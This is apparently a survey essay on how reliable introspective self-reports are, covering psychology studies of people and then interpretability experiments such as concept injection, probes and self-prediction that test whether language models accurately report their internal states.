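A student thesis by Farber (2026) provides contrary evidence. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods, only 12.9% gave the top rank to the feature that had mattered most in their choices. Random guessing among the nine features would match about 11% of the time. However, 27 choices are very few for estimating how much each of nine features mattered, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates, not in the reports. Food may also differ from housing, because people know which features of food they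 ought to care about.

### Current experience

People might be wrong about why they chose something and still know what they are experiencing now. Schwitzgebel thinks they are often wrong about their current experience too.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is colour in dreams. In English-language studies from the 1930s to the 1950s, between 9% and 41% of people's answers or dream reports mentioned colour. From the 1960s, when most films were in colour, the figures were much higher. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that dreams themselves changed this much, so a great many people must have been mistaken about them. Defenders of introspection reply that people who answer questionnaires about their dreams rely on memory. People whom researchers woke during REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming, did report colour. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it suggests that questionnaires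 about dreams are unreliable.

Vision is another example, since most people think they see a wide area clearly all at once, with some haziness at the edges. When Schwitzgebel gets them to keep their eyes still and attend to what lies off to the side, most conclude with surprise that clarity drops sharply a few degrees from the centre. Defenders reply that the eyes move several times a second, so people do have all the clear experiences they report, just not simultaneously. They add that the experiences may still seem simultaneous, in which case people are right about how things seem. This second reply is less convincing, because people describe how things seem differently after the exercise, and both descriptions can't be true of the same experience. The exercise may change the experience, but then it is hard to say what anyone's ordinary visual experience is like.

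Evidence is mixed on whether people who report vivid mental images do better at imagery tasks. Schwitzgebel lists 21 studies that found no such relation, 10 that found one and 13 with mixed results. One problem with vividness ratings is that people cannot compare their images with anyone else's.

A bodily response may be a better check on reports of mental imagery than a task. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found that people's pupils were smaller when imagining bright shapes than when imagining dark ones, and that the difference was larger for people who reported more vivid images. Eighteen people who said they had no mental images showed no difference as a group, though their pupils reacted normally to real light. So people may well be right about whether they have images at all, even if their finer ratings of vividness mean little.

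Schwitzgebel also discusses echolocation. Blindfolded students can use echoes to judge roughly how far away a board is, yet most people would deny that they ever hear where silent objects are. Defenders of introspection reply that this denial is a general belief about human abilities, which people don't form by attending to an experience.

These replies mostly attribute the mistake to something other than introspection, such as memory or background belief. They show that introspection in a narrow sense could be reliable despite all these errors, but they don't show that it is. They also don't help a hearer much, because the hearer usually can't tell whether the speaker is introspecting, remembering or guessing.

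Schwitzgebel thinks people judge their current experience reliably when they can draw on what they know about the world. If a woman knows she is looking at a large red object in good light, that supports her judgment that she is experiencing red. If a man knows his wife has just insulted him, that supports his judgment that the arousal he feels is anger. Schwitzgebel also trusts people about things they need to get right to function, such as roughly where a pain is, whether they are hungry, and the gist of what they are thinking. He trusts them much less about the exact place or quality of a pain, the detail in a mental image, whether a thought came in words, or whether an emotion feels as if it is in the body.

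Using one's circumstances to identify a feeling helps only when they suggest the right answer. The student whom the fraternity touched with an icicle also relied on his beliefs about his circumstances, but they were false. If Ines knows that a long meeting has just ruined her afternoon, she is more likely to be right when she calls her feeling irritation. If she relies instead on her colleague's cheerful assumption that nothing is wrong, the same habit misleads her.

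### Thinking aloud and random sampling

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of reports about thinking depends on what the investigator asks for. Someone doing a sum can say her thoughts aloud as they occur, for example "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". She is already attending to these thoughts, so she doesn't need to infer anything to report them. If the investigator asks why she took a step, she has to explain it, and doing so may involve a theory about herself or change how she does the sum. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained many of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson had collected.

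In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but made almost no difference to how well they did, so it seems to leave most thinking intact. Having to explain their thinking tended to improve their results, which suggests that explaining changed the thinking. The evidence that people's reports are also accurate is more indirect. The steps people mention often fit the time they take, where they look and the answers they give. Edward Russo, Eric Johnson and Debra Stephens found in 1989 that reports given after the event were worse, with a good deal of forgetting and invention.

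The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies everyday experience by sampling it at random. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at unpredictable moments, typically six times a day, and note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. Within a day, an interviewer questions them closely about each moment and discourages generalisations and explanations. The method demands less of participants' memory and stops them from choosing which moments to report, but the interviewer may teach them what to say.

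When Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt sampled 30 students in this way, inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the moments, though the share ranged from none to three quarters across individuals. Hurlburt reports that people who say they always think in words are often surprised by how few words they find. If the samples are accurate, these people's general beliefs about their own minds are badly wrong. But Schwitzgebel distrusts even immediate reports of whether a thought came in words, and he remained doubtful about many details after he and Hurlburt had interviewed a participant together.

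There is little independent evidence to decide between them. In a 2016 study, Hurlburt and colleagues scanned the brains of five trained participants. An area involved in hearing became more active when the participants reported spontaneous inner speech, and less active when they silently repeated words on instruction. This suggests that the reports of spontaneous speech tracked something real. But the study had only five participants, and there is no agreed sign of inner speech, so we can't conclude from it how often such reports are true.

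### Lasting traits

Researchers can check people's ratings of their own traits against their behaviour and against ratings by people who know them. In a 2010 study by Simine Vazire, 165 people rated their own personalities and then took a series of behavioural tests. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each person. People were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety and emotional instability, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. The people themselves, their friends and the strangers judged traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, about equally well.

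Vazire had predicted this pattern. Anxiety is hard for others to see, so the person who feels it has an advantage. Intelligence is so desirable that people find it hard to judge their own impartially. If she is right, the same person can answer some questions on a questionnaire accurately and others poorly. This supports Buijsman's suggestion that we should judge a belief's reliability by cases with similar content.

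The behavioural tests are an imperfect standard, since someone can feel anxious without showing it, and her correct self-rating would be scored as a mistake. An earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl used everyday behaviour instead. Participants and people close to them rated how often the participants did ordinary things, and a portable device recorded snippets of sound over four days. On average, the people close to them were as accurate as the participants themselves. So Ines's friends may know as well as she does whether she is irritable, even if she is better at telling whether she is irritated now.

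### One mechanism or several

Differences in accuracy between self-reports are weak evidence that separate mechanisms produce them. The women who read the applicant's file were right about what affected one judgment and wrong about the others, but applying common theories in every case would explain both results. People can also be more accurate about how they decide than observers who have seen the same choices. This is more informative, because it suggests that some of these reports draw on something besides common theories and public evidence, whether introspection or private memory.

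That makes it harder to assign errors about causes to a separate mechanism, as Michaelian wanted to. If the mechanism people use to identify their thoughts also helps them report how they weighed two homes, its track record includes some reports about causes. That record might still be good, because it would include the accurate reports that Morris and colleagues found as well as the errors.

Some of the most direct evidence for several mechanisms comes from experiments by the psychologist Anthony Marcel. He asked people to report a faint light by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes", and on the same trial they often reported the light with one response and denied it with another. Marcel thought more than one kind of awareness might have access to a single experience. Defenders of introspection suggest instead that preparing to blink may help people see the light, in which case the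 way they report changes the experience. Because the light was very faint, the result also may not apply to something as obvious as a severe headache.

| Kind of report | Conditions | How researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of position | Identical stockings, question after the choice | Compared choices across positions | Nearly all denied an influence, perhaps correctly |
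| Influence of an anchor | One example before an estimate | Measured how far estimates shifted | Same moderate influence reported whether it was large or absent |
| Reasons for choosing a face | Photographs secretly switched | Recorded who noticed | 13% of switches noticed at once, at most 26% in all |
| Weight given to features | Nine listed features, 100 choices, instruction to pay attention | Modelled each person's choices and compared paid observers | Average correlation of 0.57 to 0.86, better than observers |
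| Colour in dreams | Mostly questionnaires and later reports | Compared answers across decades | Large shift that probably reflects error |
| Vividness of images | Ratings without a shared scale | Compared performance on tasks | 10 studies found a relation, 21 found none, 13 were mixed |
| Thoughts during a task | Spoken as they occur, without explanation | Compared silent work, timing and eye movements | Performance almost unchanged, accuracy supported indirectly |
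| Experience at random moments | Beeper, notes and interview within a day | Scanned five people's brains | Some support, but no rate of true reports |
| Personality traits | Ratings by self, friends and strangers | Tested behaviour | Self best on anxiety, friends best on intellect, all similar on extraversion |

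## Experiments that set a language model's state and check its report

Researchers can seldom observe a person's state directly or set it precisely, so most of their checks on human reports are indirect. They can do both with a language model, at least in a limited sense, which makes it much easier to find out when a report is accurate. But a state that an experimenter sets may be quite unlike the states the model has in ordinary use.

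### Planting a state

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the first layer this list encodes little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer it determines the model's prediction of the next token. In these experiments, an internal state is a pattern in the numbers at the layers in between.

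Researchers can record these numbers, change them, and run the same text through the model again, so the two runs differ only in that change. They can't do this with Ines, because that would require replaying her afternoon with only her mood changed.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine versions of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, where he works. His main experiment used concept injection, which goes as follows:

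1. He asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded the activity at one layer just before it replied.
2. He subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern specific to dust.
3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
4. On some trials he multiplied the pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activity at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On clean trials he added nothing.

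The last step adds the pattern *v*, multiplied by the strength *s*, to the model's activity *h*, which becomes *h* + *sv*. In a successful trial, the model answers that it detects a thought about dust, although nothing in the text mentions dust.

Lindsey counts a statement as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
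- Internality: the influence doesn't run through the model's own earlier output. A model that has written three sentences about the sea, and infers from them that the sea is on its mind, fails this test.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it says so. A pattern for "love" might simply make "love" the likeliest way to finish the sentence "I am thinking about". The sentence would be true, but the model would have recognised nothing beforehand.

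A basic process reliabilist requires only that a process be accurate often enough. Grounding resembles Nozick's idea that knowledge tracks the truth, and internality rules out inferences like the one Ines might make about her mood from her emails. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to demonstrate it directly. As indirect evidence, he points out that he asked a yes-or-no question, and an impulse to talk about dust doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

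### How often the reports were right

Lindsey tried 50 randomly chosen words at many layers. Another model graded the answers and counted one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the nine production models claimed a detection in 100 clean trials.

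A "yes" was therefore rarely wrong, but a "no" was only weak evidence that no pattern had been planted. Having no false alarms in 100 trials is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%, and at that rate many "yes" answers could be wrong if planted patterns were rare. Choosing the best setting after trying many also tends to inflate the result, though a slightly different prompt gave a similar detection rate of 18%.

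Success depended on the layer and strength of the injection. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. When the pattern was weak, the model usually answered that it detected nothing. When it was too strong, the model wrote about the injected concept instead of answering, as when an injection of "vegetables" led it to describe how good they are for you. Some failures combined the two. After an injection of "ocean", one answer denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. With injections at later layers, the model sometimes claimed a detection only after the injected word had appeared in its answer, which fails the internality test.

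Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success with every category of word. Base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, raised many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also raised many false alarms.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers seemed related to that concept in the right way. The good results therefore come mainly from a prompt that tells the model what to look for. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

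### What the model detects

An injection might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. That result doesn't hold for every model or test. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ely Hahami and colleagues, which found that some apparent detections partly reflect a general shift towards affirmative answers, although this shift didn't explain the results on a harder version of the task, with ten sentences.

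Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activity" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same occasions, so his results can't show which of these the model detected. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which the wording of the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody injects anything. Four models with publicly available weights often classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Lindsey's models, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access.

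They conclude that the reports may reflect only a general sensitivity to anomalies. They argue that introspection in their strong sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state, which accuracy alone can't establish. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers grew too large and be right nearly every time without introspecting in that sense.

A reliabilist can accept such a program as a reliable source, as we accept a thermometer. But the gaslight trials are a problem for reliabilists too, because the reports in them are false, and these trials are the equivalent of barn façades. A model that can't tell an unusual prompt from an injection may answer correctly when there are no unusual prompts, but wrongly once they are common. But if the report were only "something unusual is affecting me", the same answer might be correct in both kinds of trial.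 So the results suggest that these models could be more reliable about a vague claim than about the specific one they are asked to make.

Naming the concept seems even harder. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment in models with public weights. Their results depended heavily on the prompt, but they found evidence of introspection beyond what their controls could explain. They argue that models can detect an anomaly without identifying its content. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the models in Lederman and Mahowald's study often confabulated the concept's identity. Lindsey had found something similar when injecting random patterns, which stand for no known concept. At four times the usual strength, these injections produced apparent detections in 9 of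 100 trials, and the words the model named followed no discernible pattern.

### How the prompt changes the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of context-relative reliability. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model. They planted a pattern for one of nine concepts in its middle layers, only while the model processed a first exchange with wording fixed in advance. Then they removed the pattern and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect the injection only from stored activity. Reporting a state that has just passed still counts as introspection on the usual philosophical definition.

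The researchers measured the probability of the answer "yes" directly, without generating many answers and counting. With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document arguing that language models can introspect, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

In a test with equal numbers of injected and clean trials, a "yes" would be right about 98% of the time with the document, and a "no" 62% of the time. Without the document, a "yes" would be right 60% of the time and a "no" almost exactly half the time. The document made a nearly useless report informative, even though it had no information about whether any given trial contained an injection.

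Models do not always report accurately when someone explains introspection to them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the test on two larger models. The table gives the average of the accuracy on injected trials and the accuracy on clean ones, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Without a document | With the document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
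| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document made Llama less accurate than guessing. With it, the probability of a "yes" was 97% on clean trials and about 73% on injected ones (inferred from the accuracy figure). A user who gave Llama the document because it had worked for Qwen would therefore have been right more often by believing the opposite of Llama's answers.

The main Qwen model did best when the question didn't mention injection and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Its accuracy on that question ranged from 68% to 84% depending on the document, and was highest with meaningless Latin filler text. This is awkward for a reliabilist who wants a principled way to choose the relevant context, because "prompts with filler text" looks like a category one would pick only after seeing the results. The question may also be easier because it is about salience rather than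 injection. A planted pattern could make a concept salient, and the model could answer correctly without detecting that anyone had intervened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The researchers also checked whether injection made the model more likely to say "yes" in general. With the plain description of the experiment, injection shifted answers to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted answers to questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Random noise of the same size as the concept patterns raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept patterns. Noise therefore doesn't explain the effect, though the model's uncertainty may explain some of it.

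Disagreements about replication seem to depend largely on such details. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues didn't find the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. They also found little effect in that model without a document in the prompt, but accuracy was 79% to 94% with any of the documents they tried. If nearby errors rule out knowledge, this counts heavily against the models, since a small change to the prompt would have produced a wrong answer. Someone who counts only the actual prompt could reply that a tested prompt gives reliable answers as long as users keep to that prompt and the model it was tested on.

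### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

The Qwen model could carry information about an injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that works out which word the model would produce if an earlier layer's activity were the last layer's. After an injection, a strong tendency towards "yes" appeared at around layer 48 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where it approached 100% in some conditions. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

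This resembles Ines correctly believing she is irritated but politely saying she is fine. The comparison assumes that the signal is something like a belief, which the experiment doesn't establish. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models not to claim unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in the text models learn from, or that the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. They didn't test these explanations.

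They do cite some evidence for the first from Macar and colleagues, who suppressed a pattern associated with refusing requests in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials contained an injection, a "yes" would still be right about 90% of the time, and the model would miss far fewer injections. A low detection rate in ordinary answers may therefore underestimate what a model can detect. But a user who sees only the answers can't benefit from a signal that doesn't appear in them.

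Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the same kind of internal reading to identify which of the nine concepts they had planted. With the document on introspection, the reading at layer 62 was "programming" on 99.7% of the trials in which programming was planted. However, it was "programming" on 43% of all trials, so that reading was right only about 26% of the time. A reading of "love" was right about 89% of the time, although it occurred on only 39% of the trials in which love was planted. If we follow Buijsman and judge a belief by cases with the same content, the reading is much more reliable about love, even though it detected a larger share of the programming trials.

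### The parts of a model that produce a report

Reliabilists who classify processes by their mechanisms usually have to guess what the mechanisms are. In a language model, investigators can look for them by changing one part at a time. Zou and colleagues did this with a task whose answers need no interpretation. The model reads a text with ten labelled words. The experimenter injects a pattern at one of these words or makes no change, and the model must answer with the label of the altered word or "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't use what it has already written as evidence.

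The tested models came from three families. The labels were digits, letters or number words, either in their usual order or shuffled. The table gives the average over these six combinations.

| Model | Named the right place after an injection | Answered "none" on clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time, so all three models did well. But these averages combine very different results for different labels. Gemma named the right place 84% of the time with digits in order and 39% with shuffled number words. On clean trials, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time with letters in order but only 13% with shuffled digits. Whether a model reports its state correctly therefore depends strongly on labels that have nothing to do with that state.

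The figures also come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues first chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. They tested the model on concepts from this group that they hadn't used to find the mechanism. The results may well hold for other concepts of the same kind, but they don't measure how often a model would locate a randomly chosen one. Each figure for clean trials is based on only 30 sets of words.

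The mechanism involves attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Zou and colleagues tested what a head does by replacing its output in one run with its output from another run of the same text. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, strongly affected whether the model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, strongly affected which place it named.

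In the most informative test, they gave the gate heads the outputs from an injection at one place and the router heads the outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' place in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' place in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads instead received outputs from a clean run, the models reported far fewer injections, even when the router heads still carried information about the place. A model can therefore have the information it needs to locate an injection and still answer "none".

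The size of the planted change didn't explain well why models located some concepts better than others. The changes in the gate heads were only slightly larger for concepts that the models located accurately. The bigger difference was that these changes lined up better with what the heads respond to. A strong state can therefore go unreported because the components that produce the report don't respond to it.

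This is the sort of evidence Lyons wanted for deciding which processes are distinct. Detecting that something changed and working out where it changed seem to use partly different components, so a model could be reliable about one and not the other. But the findings don't settle how finely to divide the process. Zou and colleagues identified the heads using only digits in order, but changing those heads also had clear effects on average across all six versions. If one mechanism handles every version, someone who requires the whole mechanism to be reliable would use Gemma's average of 66%, while someone who counts only today's kind of label could use 84%.

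Lindsey also found signs that other reports depend on different mechanisms. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually replied that the answer was an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity at the earlier sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced answer.

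The result resembles the experiment in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen, except that here the experimenter changed the internal record of the intention rather than the photograph. The model's report apparently depended on that record, so it was grounded even when it was false. In Opus 4.1, injection produced this effect most strongly at a layer a little over halfway through the model, and had no such effect at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts. Success at one kind of self-report is therefore weak evidence of success at another, even in the same model.

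### States that arise in a conversation

All the injection results concern a pattern that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Lindsey accepts that this may misrepresent how well models introspect under more natural conditions. Natural states might be harder to report because they don't stand out from their surroundings, or easier because training could have given models a use for information about them.

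An instruction can also set a model's state more gently. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The pattern for aquariums was stronger in their activity than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But he didn't ask the models to report what they were thinking about, and if he had, they could have taken the answer from the instruction.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, instead compared reports with states that arose during conversations. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left the question out of the continuing conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns.

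As an independent measure, Martorell and Bianchi trained probes, which look for a known pattern in a model's activity. They built the happiness probe from the difference between a model's activity when instructed to write happily and when instructed to write sadly. When they added this pattern to a model's activity, another model rated its writing as happier. Instructions to write happily or sadly also moved the probe's score in the expected direction. The probes for the other three states passed similar tests in nearly every model. The probes may still measure only the emotion that the writing expresses, not a further state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models feel anything.

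Planting a pattern while asking for the matching rating moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. This test alone suggests that the ratings are fairly well grounded, but they hardly followed the states that arose naturally. Only 13 of the 32 combinations showed a clear positive relation between the rating and the state just before the question, and in those the probe explained on average 2% of the variation in the ratings. Over the ten turns, the average probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of these states rose.

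Ratings matched the activity at the start of the answer much better, where the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the combinations with a clear positive relation. But the question itself had moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of an ordinary reply at the same point in the conversation. A neutral question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far, so the question's emotional subject can't be the main cause. Perhaps any request for a single number has this effect.

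If a question irritates Ines, her earlier mood may be gone by the time she answers. A model, however, can still draw on stored activity from earlier tokens, as the Qwen model did when it detected a past injection. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models used this stored activity when they rated their states. The planted patterns were present while the model answered, which may be why they changed the ratings when natural states didn't. A good result with a planted state is therefore a poor guide to how well these models report a natural one.

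The ratings weren't specific to each state either. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, where 8 would be expected by chance. A finer comparison found that ratings were related to their own probes slightly more closely than chance would predict. Overlap between the probes explained little of this lack of specificity. The models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of the user. For focus, this relationship was closer than the one with their ratings of "the assistant", which is another description of the model itself.

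Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings didn't follow the earlier state any more closely. Martorell and Bianchi tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters, which they had compressed to save computing power, and used one wording of each question. The models also had to answer immediately with a number. A model that could first look back over the conversation might do better.

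### Which states a model can put into words

A model may report some natural states badly because most of its activity never becomes available for reporting. Gurnee and colleagues tried to identify the activity that does. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how much a small change in activity would raise the chance that the model produces that token now or later, averaging across a thousand texts. Because of this averaging, a pattern of activity counts as reportable if it tends to lead to a word, even when the model isn't about to produce that word.

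Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these patterns, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to a person's deliberate plans, and the rest of the model's activity to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing. The reportable patterns were clearest in the middle layers. When one Claude model counted to five, for example, they included "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

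If this is right, an investigator should expect accurate reports mainly about the states in this small set, and guesses about the rest. The method also reads states that nobody has planted, so investigators could compare its readings with a model's reports in ordinary use. But the readings aren't fully independent of those reports, because the method identifies a state by its tendency to make the model produce a certain word. If a pattern made a model call itself calm regardless of what else was going on inside it, the method would read that pattern as "calm". The basic method also covers only concepts that match a single token, so it could pick out "angry" more easily than "angry about the meeting".

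## Whether a model's accurate report comes from self-access and holds outside the test

A language model can describe itself correctly without drawing on any internal state. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A model that says it is GPT-4o may be repeating its training text or its instructions. A model that says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers may have learned this from training examples in which someone marked its answers wrong. Another model given the same material could say the same things about it. A model can also draw conclusions about itself from what it has just written.

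Concept injection largely rules out these outside explanations, because nothing in the text reveals which pattern the experimenter injected. But they are harder to rule out for reports about a model's habits, preferences and reasons, which are what users mostly want to know about.

### Whether a causal link is enough

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding definition of introspection. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply the definition to two answers from Google's Gemini models.

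In one of Comșa and Shanahan's examples, Gemini wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its writing process. It claimed to have jotted down ideas, pictured the savanna and read the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating the way people describe writing. They allow that parts of the description might loosely correspond to something real, since the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones, but they don't count the description as introspection.

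The other answer concerned Gemini's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. It answered "low" at a low setting, after writing that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and "high" at a high setting, after writing about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They were clarifying a concept and didn't measure how often such answers are right.

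Lindsey's internality criterion would exclude the temperature case, because the influence runs through the model's own output. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. Someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading he relied on, but he hasn't introspected.

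On one account, introspection requires privileged self-access. A model has this if some process gives it information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The model needn't be right every time. Computation is limited because an outsider might discover the same facts by laboriously analysing the model's activity. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as the human comparison, since people can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

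A comparative definition oddly implies that a model would no longer count as introspecting if someone invented an easy and accurate way to read its states from outside, even though nothing in the model had changed. Still, the definition captures why anyone would ask a model about itself, since the model's report adds nothing if an outsider can learn as much from the same text with the same effort.

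Song and colleagues also tested temperature reports from two GPT models and two newer Gemini models. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models judging the same sentences did no worse than the model that had written them, and neither did better than chance. One word in a prompt can easily make the output a misleading guide to the temperature. But about two thirds of the requests specified a style unrelated to the temperature, so we can't tell from this test how well self-reports or other models' judgments work on plain requests.

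### Knowledge without self-access

A process reliabilist doesn't have to settle what the word "introspection" means, because self-knowledge can come from other sources. A user can also learn about a model from a report based on accurate training text.

But the route determines where a report is likely to fail. A report based on training text goes wrong when developers change the model after people have written about it. An inference from output goes wrong when something other than the state shaped the output, as the word "crazy" did. Self-access might stay accurate in both cases but fail in others, for instance when the components that produce the report don't respond to the state. Two models could therefore get the same score on a test for different reasons and then perform very differently in new conditions, so knowing how a source works helps an investigator judge whether a test result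 will hold elsewhere.

Privileged self-access doesn't guarantee reliability either. If a model is right about something 40% of the time and outsiders are right about it 30% of the time, the model has privileged self-access but is still wrong more often than not.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues tested the comparison with an outsider experimentally. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would reply "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They checked by giving it the prompt in a separate conversation. Models were poor at this at first, so the researchers trained them further (fine-tuned them) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

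On new sets of prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behavior 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

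Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would reply and then extracting the property from that reply. This would be real but narrow access, since users could learn from it what the model would say but not why.

The self-predictions were more accurate than outsiders' predictions, but they were still wrong slightly more than half the time, so they fall short of the usual reliabilist standard. In another test, the researchers trained Llama to predict whether it would be swayed by prompts such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Llama's reports on this subject were fairly reliable, but a user could have learned as much from another model.

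Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a problem for the main result. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. It might therefore predict itself best just because its guesses about models in general are more accurate for models like itself. A fairer test would compare its predictions about itself with a nearly identical model's predictions about it.

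They looked for such an advantage in 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence in a pair, usually one grammatical and one not. Separately, they asked the model which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they followed the probabilities of a nearly identical model. After allowing for similarity between models, they found no such advantage. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result, including on nonsense text, where there was no correct answer to make the models agree.

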